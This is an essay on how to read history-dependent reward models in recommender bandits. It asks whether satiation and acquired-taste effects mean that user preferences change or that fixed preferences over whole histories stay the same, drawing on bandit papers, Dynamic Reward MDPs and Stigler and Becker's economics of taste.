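# Preference change or fixed preferences over histories: how to read reward models that depend on past use

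## Rewards that depend on past use, and two ways to read them

A recommender system is software that chooses the next song, news story or advertisement for a person. Many of these systems rely on a reward model, a formula that predicts how well the person will respond to each item. The simplest reward models give each item a fixed number for each person. But people tire of a favourite song if they hear it ten times in a day, then enjoy it again after a week without it, and they may need to try a bitter drink several times before they like it. Researchers have therefore built models with a history-dependent reward, where the reward for an item depends on which items the system picked before.

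When a model predicts that a user's response to an item will rise or fall with use, it is unclear whether the user's preferences are changing. If they are, the designer has to decide which of the user's successive preferences the system should serve, and whether the system should have changed them at all. If they are not, the task is more like scheduling, because the user wants a certain mix of items and the system has to find it. Two people can accept every prediction the model makes and still disagree about whether the user's preferences changed.

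### Bandit models

Most of the models in question are bandit models, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each round, a system picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward, much as a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. For a music service, the arms are songs or genres, and the reward is whatever the service records as the listener's response, such as a rating or a click. The goal is to get the highest expected total reward over all the rounds. Because the payouts are unknown at the start, the system has to use some rounds to try different arms (exploration) before it can rely on the ones that look best (exploitation). Researchers score a method by its regret, the gap between its total and the total of an ideal player who knew the payouts from the start.

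*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the textbook version before testing it on people. This version also assumes that each arm's reward distribution stays the same throughout. Individual rewards may vary, but their average doesn't change, so the ideal player pulls one arm every time. Applied to dinner, that would mean eating at the same restaurant every night. Leqi and colleagues point out that a diner who liked a recommendation the first time may enjoy it less each time it is repeated.

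To handle this, modellers add a user state, which is whatever about the user affects the reward for an item. It might be how sick the listener is of a song, or how used to it they are. The system's picks change the state, which in turn changes the rewards.

### A song that wears thin

Satiation is a fall in an option's reward after repeated use, often reversed by rest. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, modelled it by giving each arm a satiation level that climbs with use and drains away with rest. Leaving out random noise, the level follows

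s(t) = γ(s(t−1) + u(t−1))

and an arm that the system picks at time t pays

reward(t) = b − λs(t).

Here s(t) is the arm's satiation level at time t, which is zero until the first play. The term u(t−1) is 1 if the system played the arm in the previous round and 0 if it did not. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much satiation carries over from one round to the next. The base reward b is the arm's reward when satiation is zero. The parameter λ converts satiation into lost reward, so a larger λ means the user minds repetition more. Each arm can have its own b, γ and λ. Leqi and colleagues give the example of someone who can enjoy tacos two days running but needs time to recover from a steakhouse.

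For example, a listener might have two songs. Song A has b = 10, λ = 4 and γ = 0.5. Song B always gives a reward of 7.5 because the listener never tires of it (its λ is 0). The satiation level for A starts at 0, so the first play gives a reward of 10. That play raises the level to 0.5(0 + 1) = 0.5, so a second play in a row gives 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8. The level then rises to 0.5(0.5 + 1) = 0.75, and a third play gives 7. If the listener kept playing A for ever, the level would approach 1 and the reward would approach 6. The reward recovers when the listener takes a break from A. After three plays of A the level is 0.875; one round of B lowers it to about 0.44, and A would then give 8.25.

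With three rounds there are eight possible playlists.

| Playlist | Reward in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 10, 7.5, 9 | 26.5 |
| AAB | 10, 8, 7.5 | 25.5 |
| BAA | 7.5, 10, 8 | 25.5 |
| AAA | 10, 8, 7 | 25 |
| ABB | 10, 7.5, 7.5 | 25 |
| BAB | 7.5, 10, 7.5 | 25 |
| BBA | 7.5, 7.5, 10 | 25 |
| BBB | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 | 22.5 |

At the start, song A gives a reward of 10 and song B gives 7.5. After two plays of A, its reward is down to 7, so B is better. A system that always took the higher immediate reward would play AAB for a total of 25.5, one point less than ABA, which separates the two plays of A.

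### A taste that grows

Rewards can also rise as an option gets more use. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) defines a rising bandit as one in which an arm's expected reward depends on how many times the system has pulled that arm and never falls as the count goes up.

Suppose item C gives a reward of 2 on its first play, 5 on its second, and 8 on its third, fourth and fifth, while item D always gives 6. C could be a difficult kind of jazz and D a pleasant pop station. D gives the higher reward until the user has played C twice, and after that C does. Over five rounds, playing only C gives a total of 31, playing only D gives 30, and any mixture gives between 25 and 29. Over four rounds, playing only D gives 24 and playing only C gives 23. The better choice therefore depends on how long the user will stay, which a system may know better than the user does.

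Song A's reward drifts back to 10 if the listener stops playing it, but in the rising bandit nothing undoes the effect of the first two plays of C, so a user who reaches a reward of 8 stays at 8.

Psychologists have evidence for effects of this kind. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, review work on mere exposure, people's tendency to like a thing more because they have encountered it more often. In one experiment they cite, participants saw repeated images of made-up products, and each extra exposure to a product's proportions raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain shrank to 0.03 points.

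Habit is easily confused with acquired taste. In the model from *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007), a consumer gets used to a level of consumption, and enjoyment depends on how far the next helping exceeds that level. Past use therefore makes the same helping less enjoyable, but it also makes going without worse, which raises the value of one more unit. A person can come to need a thing more while liking it less, so rising consumption in a log of behaviour might reflect either habit or acquired taste. C is the simpler case, where the enjoyment itself rises.

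### Two readings of the same numbers

The word "preference" can mean two things here. A next-step preference is a person's ranking of what to have next, given what they have already had. The listener's next-step preference puts A above B at the start and B above A after two plays of A. A history preference is a person's ranking of complete sequences of consumption. If the listener ranks playlists by their totals, the table above shows their history preference, with ABA at the top and BBB at the bottom.

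The two rankings can put different options first at the same moment. After one play of A, the listener gets more from a second A (8) than from B (7.5), so the system should play A if only the next round counts. But the best complete playlist continues with B.

On the change reading, the rewards change because the person's preferences change. The listener liked A better than B, heard A twice, and now likes B better than A. With the other pair of items, the user preferred D at first, and hearing C twice made them prefer C. A system that played C those two times gave up 5 points compared with playing D and changed the user's preference.

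On the fixed-preference reading, a single unchanging preference over histories produces the changing rewards. The listener preferred AAB to AAA before hearing any music and still does, and wanting B after two plays of A follows from that preference. Similarly, people who want coffee after dinner but not before it have not changed their tastes during the meal. The other user always ranked five plays of C above five plays of D, by 31 to 30, and three plays of D above three of C, by 18 to 15, though they may not have known this before hearing C.

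On both readings, next-step preferences shift. The readings differ on whether this shift is a change in what the person prefers or a result of fixed preferences over histories. The fixed-preference reading is natural for the songs but less so for C and D, where a user asked at the outset which item they like would sincerely answer D. Still, we can rewrite either reading as the other without changing any rewards.

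### What bandit papers call a preference

The research literature has not settled on one reading, and single papers often move between the two. In their abstract, Leqi and colleagues use the language of the change reading when they fault existing recommenders for proceeding "as though user preferences were fixed in time". In the introduction, they say that enjoyment depends on a person's "intrinsic preference" for a product together with the sequence of past exposures and the time between them. Here the preference stays fixed, and satiation is a separate effect on enjoyment. The most natural counterpart to this preference in their equation is the base reward b, which is constant. In the conclusion, they return to the evolution of preferences and suggest brand loyalty, in which the reward rises, as a case for future work. None of their theorems depends on the choice of words, but the shift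 could mislead someone who took the abstract as a finding about users.

Their equation comes from economics, where the same ambiguity appears. For satiation, Leqi and colleagues cite Baucells and Sarin (2007), *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, and the habituation paper by the same two economists writes out the satiation model. The satiation level y follows y(t+1) = γ(y(t) + x(t)), where x is the amount consumed. This is the rebounding-bandits recursion, and γ has the same name, the satiation retention factor. The enjoyment of a helping is v(y + x) − v(y), the extra utility on top of what the consumer is still full of, and a discounted sum of these increments gives one number to each whole stream of consumption. With one unit per play of song A and v(z) = 12z − 2z², the increments are 10, 8 and 7 for three plays in a row, and 9 for a play after one round's rest. One fixed utility function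 over complete sequences can therefore generate all of song A's rewards, which makes this a very clear case of the fixed-preference reading. Yet in the abstract of the habituation paper, Baucells and Sarin write that the satiation and habituation levels "induce changes in preferences". In the published version, *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* (2010), they use the milder wording that preferences "depend on" the two levels.

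In models with many related items, whether preferences change depends on which quantity is called the preference. Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, describe each song by a list of features and the user by a matching list of weights, θ*, which they say represents the user's preferences. The reward measures how well the song matches the weights. Because this misses the "nonstationarity of the users' preferences", they build a memory matrix from recent plays and place it between the song and θ*, which stays fixed. If the songs have no features in common and the matrix has exponent −1, a song's reward falls to a half of its original value after one play and a third after two; with exponent +1, it doubles and then triples. Songs that share features affect one another, so with a negative exponent, a run of rock also lowers the reward for pop-rock, though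 by less. Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, use the same construction. They write that users' preferences are "often inherently nonstationary", but they keep θ* constant and call the product of the memory matrix and θ* the "effective preference parameter". The user's preferences therefore change every round only if the word refers to this product rather than to θ*.

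*Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) is a title that states the change reading. Their model has a single state q for the user, a kind of general goodwill towards the platform that starts at 1. The chance of a click is q times the item's inherent reward, which is a fixed number. Each item also pulls q towards a level of its own, so clickbait lowers goodwill and good content raises it. Khosravi and colleagues note that the inherent rewards "do not change" and only pass through the state, and in a footnote they use "evolving preference" and "long-term" effects interchangeably. Because q multiplies every item's reward equally, the ranking by immediate reward never changes, whereas song A and song B swap places. Suppose a clickbait advertisement has inherent reward 0.6 and an honest one 0.5. When bad advertisements have lowered q to 0.6, the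 chances of a click are 0.36 and 0.30, so the user is less likely to click on either, but clickbait still ranks first.

Curmei and colleagues are more consistent. They adopt the change reading in their notation, writing the user's preference as a vector with a time index and letting exposure move it. To model mere exposure, they move the vector a fixed fraction of the way towards each item the system shows. If a user's taste for sport starts at 0.2, a sports clip sits at 1 and the fraction is one half, two clips raise the taste to 0.6 and then 0.8. They chose this reading partly for simplicity, and they say their formulas still need checking against data before anyone uses them to model a real system.

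In their 2023 field test, Leqi and colleagues treated the looser usage as a hypothesis to test. They equate an arm's reward distribution with the user's preference for it, and they call satiation a form of "evolving preference". They had participants rate 50 newspaper comics, ten from each of five genres, on a nine-point scale. Forty people saw the genres in rotation and 38 saw them in blocks of ten, but both groups read the same comics. Three genres got higher average ratings in rotation: liberal political cartoons by 0.57 points, conservative ones by 0.45 and family comics by 0.29. Differences for the other two genres were too small to tell from chance. People who seldom read comics rated every genre higher in rotation, while daily readers rated every genre higher in blocks.

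The authors conclude that user preferences are not fixed, even within half an hour. The ratings do refute the textbook assumption that each genre has one fixed reward distribution. But they are compatible with a fixed preference over histories. An occasional reader who had always liked a varied run of comics better than a block would produce these ratings, and so would a daily reader who had always liked blocks. Each participant in the comparison saw only one order, and nobody had to rank the two.

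Some recent papers avoid the issue by modelling something other than preferences. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) study health prompts, such as phone messages that urge people to get up and walk. Too many prompts dull the response, and a pause restores it. They describe this as a change in the effectiveness of an action, with a constant for each type of prompt and a state that changes over time, so they don't need to say what the person prefers. Rising bandits need not involve a person. Clerici and colleagues give the example of choosing which of several computer algorithms gets the next slice of processor time, where the reward rises because the algorithm gets further with its work.

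Two papers that use the same model give the clearest evidence that the wording is optional. In *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025), each action changes a hidden state, which then fades over time, and the reward depends on the current action and the state together. Three fixed matrices govern how the state fades, how actions change it, and how it combines with an action to give a reward. The paper names recommendation and advertising as applications, but it calls the hidden part a "latent state" and describes actions as influencing the future state of the environment. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equations and no new data about users, but it describes the hidden state as a preference, introducing the model with the remark that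 repeated recommendations "can change a user's latent preferences".

Hwang and colleagues nevertheless measure their algorithm against the best complete sequence of actions, with the three matrices held constant. This comparison uses a ranking of whole sequences that stays the same in every round. Advocates of the fixed-preference reading will take this ranking to be the user's own preference over histories, while advocates of the change reading will say it belongs to the designer, who has added up the judgments of a series of different users.

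## How each reading can be rewritten as the other

A reward log records which items a system picked and the reward each one brought. It cannot show which reading is correct, because an advocate of either one can write a model that fits any log exactly.

### From changing rewards to one fixed function

On the change reading, song A's rewards of 10, 8 and 7 come from three sets of tastes: those of a fresh listener, a listener who has just heard A once, and a sated listener who has heard it twice. All three value B at 7.5. To merge the three into one, we can make the past an input to the formula. Leqi and colleagues do this in the rebounding-bandits paper. They substitute the equation for the satiation level into itself until only the record of plays is left:

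reward(t) = b − λ[γu(t−1) + γ²u(t−2) + … + γ^(t−1)u(1)]

Here u again marks the rounds in which the system played the song. After two plays of A, the formula gives 10 − 4(0.5 + 0.25) = 7. The constants b, λ and γ stay the same, so a single function gives all three rewards from different inputs.

Computer scientists call this move state augmentation, a technique from the theory of Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores a step from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the current state must hold everything about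 the past that matters for what comes next.

Rewards often break this condition. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not had it yet. If the state lists only current requests and deliveries, the same action in the same state sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't. Recording the outstanding request in the state fixes this.

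In the song example, the state must also include past plays. Without them, each song would have one fixed reward, so ABA and AAB would have the same total because they contain the same songs. But the listener's totals are 26.5 and 25.5. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) studies goals that no reward function on the given states can express, and attributes this to the Markov condition. The paper does not study history-based rewards but notes that they raise the question of whether the state must change too.

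The model must store some of song A's history, but not much. Leqi and colleagues store two numbers per song: n, the number of rounds since its last play, and x, the amount by which satiation reduced the reward at that play. The expected reward is then b − γⁿ(x + λ). Suppose b = 10, γ = 0.5 and λ = 4. After two plays of A in a row, n is 1 and x is 2, so playing A again would give 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7. If the system plays B once first, n rises to 2 and A would give 8.5.

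A fixed function of the whole history can fit any listener's ratings. Suppose someone rates a song 10 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday for no visible reason. Tuesday's history is longer than Monday's, so the two ratings belong to different inputs, and a fixed function may give different inputs different values. Because no series of ratings by one person could contradict such a function, its fit gives little support to the fixed-preference reading. The formula of Leqi and colleagues is more informative because it has only three constants per song and might fail to fit.

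Economists have developed fixed-preference models of this more demanding kind. In *A Taste for Variety*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer (2024) give each action a fixed basic payoff and reduce it in proportion to how often the person has chosen that action. A constant fatigue factor between 0 and 1 sets the size of the reduction, and a larger factor represents a stronger taste for variety. Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2025) give axioms for preferences that depend on how often a person has chosen each alternative, and separate an alternative's intrinsic utility from the effect of its frequency. In *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, Rozen does similar work for habits, where the effect of past consumption on present enjoyment fades geometrically over time. Rozen's representations are dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan the person ranks first today will still rank first when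 the time comes to carry it out.

### From one fixed function to changing rewards

The opposite conversion starts with a score for each complete playlist and splits it into the amounts added by each play. The listener's total is 10 after one play of A, 18 after two and 25 after three, so the plays add 10, 8 and 7. If we attach each increase to the listener's state at the time, we get three momentary reward functions. If we then call these functions the listener's preferences, the listener's preferences change.

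*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved a general result of this kind for a practical purpose. A program learning to play a game may receive its points long after the moves that earned them, which makes it hard to tell which moves were good. *RUDDER* therefore spreads the final score over the individual steps. The best policies stay the same as long as the pieces of every sequence add up to its original score.

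Many ways of spreading the score meet this condition. Three of them for the song example are:

| How to divide the total | AAB (25.5) | ABA (26.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's rating in each round | 10, 8, 7.5 | 10, 7.5, 9 |
| Everything in the last round | 0, 0, 25.5 | 0, 0, 26.5 |
| Change in the best total still possible | 26.5, −1, 0 | 26.5, 0, 0 |

The last row uses the division that Arjona-Medina and colleagues recommend, calculated for the best policy. The opening play of A gets 26.5 because ABA is still possible after it. A second A rules out ABA and leaves AAB as the best remaining playlist, so it gets −1. Each reward now includes the later consequences of the choice, so a learner that always takes the highest immediate reward will find ABA.

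The rows give different preferences for the listener in round two. By the ratings, A beats B by 8 to 7.5. If the whole score comes at the end, the two songs tie. Under the look-ahead division, B beats A by 0 to −1. A preference over histories therefore doesn't determine a single series of momentary preferences. When the log contains real ratings, they pick out one division, so the momentary functions contain information that the session total doesn't. When an engineer has divided a session's total among the songs, a reversal between two rounds may come from the engineer's formula.

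### Dynamic Reward MDPs

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduced the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), a framework that can express both readings. It adds a set of cognitive states to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state θ covers everything inside the person that affects how they evaluate a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it corresponds to the user state in a bandit model. The transition rule gives the joint probability of the next world state s and the next θ, because an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

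Any reward function in the family can score any step, including one taken while the person is in a different cognitive state, so different reward functions may favour different policies. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach. In that case, someone has to choose a utility function U(ξ) that scores each complete trajectory ξ of states, cognitive states and actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates, including the real-time objective, which adds up the rewards as the person judges each step at the time.

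A modeller writing the song example as a DR-MDP has to decide where to put satiation. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would infer about how the person, in their current cognitive state, would evaluate any step. Existing methods don't separate fullness from taste, so satiation tends to end up in θ. Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to call this a change of preference, and think that effects like not wanting a second breakfast right after the first should generally not count as reward change. They connect the question to older disputes in economics over whether tastes are fixed, including work by George Stigler and Gary Becker, but leave their framework neutral on whether such effects count.

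Whether satiation is placed in θ or s matters because R_θ(s, a, s′) includes the person judging the step but has no separate term for the cognitive state in which the step happens. If satiation appears only in θ, the fresh listener has to score every future play of A at 10, even the third in a row. For the fresh listener to score that third play at 7, s must include a record of past plays. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their reward functions cannot directly evaluate a move from one θ to another, so a wish not to be changed can only be expressed indirectly.

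### Their theorem and its condition

Carroll and colleagues state in their Theorem 2 that, for any DR-MDP and any choice of U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. The construction replaces each state with the complete history up to that moment, including past actions and cognitive states. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is U(ξ) for the finished trajectory. Every trajectory gets the same score in both models, so the same policies are optimal in both.

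With three rounds of songs, the new states are the playlists so far. The system starts with an empty list, moves to A and then to AB, and collects 26.5 if it finishes with another A. That is the highest possible total if U is the real-time objective. We could instead score every play as the fresh listener values it at the outset, with A at 10 and B at 7.5. AAA would then be best, with a total of 30. If we used the sated listener's valuation, with A at 7, BBB would be best, with 22.5. Each choice gives an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function.

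The theorem therefore applies only after someone has chosen how to score whole trajectories. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that although choosing U(ξ) turns a changing-reward problem into a fixed-reward one, the conversion doesn't help us choose U(ξ).

Even when tastes are fixed, we sometimes have to choose how to score a history. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues consider a decision maker who chooses repeatedly, forever, between two actions with basic payoffs of 1 and 10. With a fatigue factor of 0.9, the best steady mixture uses the better action about 55% of the time and gives a long-run average of about 3.05. The decision maker could instead alternate between blocks of each action, with each block as long as everything before it. In the long run, the average then keeps swinging between about 2.06 and 3.61. With the same tastes and payoffs, the steady mixture wins if we score a history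 by the lowest level to which its average keeps returning, and the blocks win if we score it by the highest.

### Putting the user state into the description

Carroll and colleagues argue in an appendix that the modeller cannot avoid the choice by treating θ as part of the state and writing a single reward function over the enlarged state, much as Leqi and colleagues did with satiation. The enlarged step contains two cognitive states, θ at the start of the step and θ at the end, which may evaluate the step differently. Using the one at the start is the obvious course, but it amounts to adopting the real-time objective without arguing for it or giving a reason to ignore the state at the end. If the modeller instead leaves open which θ should evaluate each step, the original question remains and is harder to discuss, because the notation cannot express how a person in one cognitive state would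 evaluate what happens to them in another.

A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), supports them. It includes a person's preferences in the state, alongside the outside world and the person's beliefs. It still needs a separate target, defined as the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory, which a system can only estimate. It also restricts the policies that a system may use. One restriction limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the trajectory when they look back on it with their final preferences. The satiation level in the state isn't enough to apply this limit to a listener who has just heard AAA, because a designer would also have to know how the sated listener rates the whole playlist, including the opening play.

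The reply works against the view that a change of notation can settle the matter. It is weaker against the factual claim that the fresh listener and the sated listener would rank complete playlists in the same way. If this is true, the different reward functions agree once s includes the past plays. The single function then describes what the user wants at every moment, and nobody had to pick one self over another. Carroll and colleagues allow for this case, since they count an ordinary MDP as a DR-MDP with only one θ. Whether a real listener fits this case depends on evaluations that bandit models leave out.

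### The missing evaluations

A cross-evaluation is the value a person in one user state gives to an outcome that would occur while they are in another. If song A plays three times in a row, a listener in each of three states (fresh, after one play, and after two plays) can evaluate each of the three plays. That gives nine evaluations, and a log of AAA contains three of them.

| Who judges | First play | Second play | Third play |
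|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh listener | 10 | ? | ? |
| Listener after one play | ? | 8 | ? |
| Listener after two plays | ? | ? | 7 |

The log records only how each self rated what it was having at the time. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about reward learning in general. If feedback always comes from the person's current cognitive state, a system never learns how the person would have evaluated the same step in a different state. More listeners or longer sessions would add more ratings of this kind, but they still wouldn't show how one self would rate what another was having.

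One way to fill the gaps is to assume that each self applies its current valuation to every play. The rows are then 10, 10, 10 for the fresh listener, 8, 8, 8 after one play and 7, 7, 7 after two. On the fixed-preference reading, all three rows are 10, 8, 7. The diagonal is the same in both cases, but the scores for whole playlists differ.

| Playlist | Fresh listener's current valuation | Sated listener's current valuation | Both listeners, fixed-preference reading |
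|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 30 | 21 | 25 |
| AAB | 27.5 | 21.5 | 25.5 |
| ABA | 27.5 | 21.5 | 26.5 |
| BBB | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

If each self applies its current valuation, the fresh listener prefers AAA to AAB by 2.5 points, while the sated listener prefers AAB by half a point. The fresh listener also ranks BBB last, while the sated listener ranks it first. On the fixed-preference reading, both give AAA 25 points and AAB 25.5, and they rank all the sequences the same way.

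The change reading doesn't require anyone to be this short-sighted. Most people know that they tire of a song with repetition, and a fresh listener who underestimates this effect might fill in their row with 10, 9 and 8. The six empty cells can hold any numbers without contradicting the log. The fixed-preference reading holds in the special case where every row gives the same ranking of complete playlists.

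### The same playlist, two verdicts

Because each reading can be rewritten as the other, both give the same predicted rewards for any sequence. Once an objective is chosen, the same policies are also optimal under both. A music service that has already decided to maximise the sum of ratings can therefore play ABA without deciding which reading is correct.

Being able to rewrite each reading as the other doesn't prove that they agree on how well the service treated its user. On the fixed-preference reading, the listener who got ABA received their favourite playlist. On the preference-change reading, suppose each self applies its current valuation to every play. The listener values A at 10 in the first round, 8 in the second and, after the break, 9 in the third. These are all above B's 7.5, so each self who lived through ABA would have put AAA first. A designer could still defend ABA by adding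 up the different selves' ratings. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this assumes that a person's good is a sum over moments and that different selves rate on a common scale, and philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

The gap is wider for the acquired taste from the previous section, where item C gives 2, 5, 8, 8 and 8 over five plays and item D always gives 6. On the fixed-preference reading, a system that steers the user to C instead of D leaves them one point better off, by 31 to 30. A newcomer who applies their current valuation throughout scores five plays of C at 10 and five of D at 30, so the same steering leaves them 20 points worse off. Once the user has acquired the taste, they score the same log of five plays of C at 40, which leaves them 10 points better off.

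## Arguments for treating tastes as fixed or as changing

We cannot determine from a reward log whether the user who came to like item C gained one point, lost 20 or gained 10, so anyone who prefers one description needs another reason for choosing it. Economists and philosophers have argued over such reasons for decades. Economists who treat tastes as fixed mostly defend the assumption by pointing to the explanations it produces. Their critics reply that these explanations are often contrived, and that some changes in what people want are real even if they complicate the theory.

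### Music and heroin with unchanging tastes

The best-known defence of fixed tastes is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), whose Latin title means "there is no disputing about tastes". Economists had usually taken this to mean that an explanation must stop at a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker made the bolder claim that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, because both will be there next year and are the same for everyone.

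To defend this, they defined utility over what a household produces rather than what it buys. The household combines goods, such as records or concert tickets, with time and skill to produce what they call commodities, such as music appreciation. A fixed utility function ranks bundles of these commodities. Commodities aren't sold in shops, but each has a shadow price, the cost to the household of producing one more unit. Past consumption can change the household's skill, and therefore the shadow price, while the utility function stays the same.

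Their first example is a remark by the economist Alfred Marshall that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Marshall put this down to a change in the person. Stigler and Becker instead write utility as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. Appreciation at date j depends on listening time t and a stock of "music capital" S:

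M(j) = M(t(j), S(j)), with S(j) = h(M(j−1), M(j−2), …, E(j))

Here E stands for education and other skills. They call music beneficially addictive because past appreciation adds to the stock, and a larger stock makes each hour of listening more productive. Suppose an hour gives a novice 2 units of appreciation and an experienced listener 4. A unit then takes the novice half an hour and the experienced listener a quarter of an hour, so the experienced listener consumes more appreciation. In the same way, item C's rewards of 2, 5 and 8 would be the amounts of appreciation that successive plays produce, with each unit worth the same to the user throughout.

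In this theory, a fall in the price of appreciation increases the time people spend on music only if their demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price. If the price halves and our listener goes from 2 units to 6, listening time rises from an hour to an hour and a half. If they go only to 3, it falls to 45 minutes. Stigler and Becker add that young people have an extra reason to listen, because music heard now lowers the price of appreciation for all the years they have left.

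Stigler and Becker treat heroin as a harmful addiction, in which past consumption depletes a stock of capital instead of building it up as in a beneficial addiction. The commodity consumed is "euphoria", and as the stock falls, each dose of heroin produces less of it. Euphoria therefore gets more expensive and the user consumes less of it, but heroin use can still grow. Suppose a dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 later. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses instead of one, while a user who cuts back to 4 needs only 0.8. Heroin use therefore grows if demand for euphoria is inelastic. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes the addiction, whereas people commonly suppose that addiction makes demand inelastic. They also predict that if a tax or a police crackdown raises the price, addicts will reduce their use of a harmfully addictive good only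 a little, and of a beneficially addictive one by much more.

The account also implies that users who accurately foresaw the effects of heroin and took it anyway are better off, by their fixed utility function, than if someone had stopped them. A critic who thinks heroin changes what people want need not accept this, because the function may represent the wishes of only one of the user's successive selves.

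Stigler and Becker also assume fixed tastes when they explain advertising, a case close to recommender systems. They argue that advertising leads consumers to believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product gives them more of a commodity they already wanted, whereas the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that it creates new wants. Because the consumers' belief may be false, an advertiser can wrong them without changing their tastes. Similarly, a designer who adopts the fixed-preference reading can't conclude from it that the system treated the user well.

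### What the assumption buys

Stigler and Becker argue that the choice between treating tastes as fixed and treating them as changing should depend on which is more productive, though they don't claim to prove that tastes are fixed. They object that taste change explains too easily, since a new taste for jazz can account for someone buying more jazz records and a new distaste can account for them buying fewer. An explanation based on prices and incomes has to fit the rest of demand theory, so evidence can contradict it in more ways. Stigler and Becker call explanations by taste ad hoc arguments that hide a failure of analysis.

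The advice has some force. Stigler and Becker suggest that people use fashionable clothes, which look like the plainest case of fickle taste, to produce social distinction. When some people gain distinction from a new style, others lose it and have to spend more effort to catch up. Explaining fashion only by saying "tastes changed" would miss this rivalry. But Stigler and Becker admit that their hypothesis is in one sense "trivial", since it only tells economists to apply standard theory as widely as they can. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is an awkward gap for a theory in which everyone has much the same tastes.

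Another problem with using the predictions about heroin as evidence for fixed tastes is that a changing-taste model could make the same predictions. They come from the equation for euphoria capital and the assumption of inelastic demand. An economist could keep both, rename the capital stock a taste for heroin, and predict the same consumption and the same response to a tax. Stigler and Becker's theory has an advantage over theories that don't say how tastes change, but not over a changing-taste model with an equally definite rule, such as the exposure formula of Curmei and colleagues. Looking for prices and incomes behind every apparent change of taste may well be a good habit for researchers, but its usefulness is weak evidence about whether any particular listener's tastes changed.

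### Derived and fundamental preferences

Everyone in this debate accepts that some preferences change. A commuter who prefers the bus to the train because she thinks the bus is faster will switch if she learns that the train is. Her preference for the bus is derived, meaning that it rests on a preference for a short journey and a belief about which is faster. A fundamental preference does not rest on any other preference. On the fixed-taste view, derived preferences can change with information and circumstances, but fundamental ones stay the same.

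In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley distinguishes three models by what can change. In the first, only the person's information changes. In the second, their prior beliefs, which they start from when interpreting new information, can also change. In the third, their fundamental desires can change as well. Only the first two models are compatible with fixed tastes.

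Any of these models could fit item C. The newcomer may always have liked intricate music and discovered by listening that C is intricate, in which case only a derived preference changed. Or listening may have given them a new liking for intricacy. Checking whether the user learned something can't settle which happened, because information can also change a fundamental preference. For example, someone may lose their fondness for parties after hearing of a death, even though they learned nothing new about parties.

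Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, collect cases of preference change that seem hard to explain by new information. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A person with racist preferences gives them up after becoming close to a neighbour of another race. Both learned things, but it is hard to name a new fact that, combined with their old preferences, would have led them to the new ones. Dietrich and List propose that different features of the options came to matter to them. A voter may always have known where the parties stand on religion and only later begin to care. Features can also stop mattering, as when someone who grows rich stops caring whether things are affordable while still knowing all about poverty.

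### The cost of keeping tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker object that explaining behavior by changes in taste is ad hoc. Bradley replies that the suppositions needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc, and that the evidence may constrain them no better. Nobody observes euphoria capital directly, for example, and an economist who infers it from a rise in heroin use can't then offer it as an independent explanation of that rise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the functions that describe how households turn goods into commodities are also very difficult to determine.

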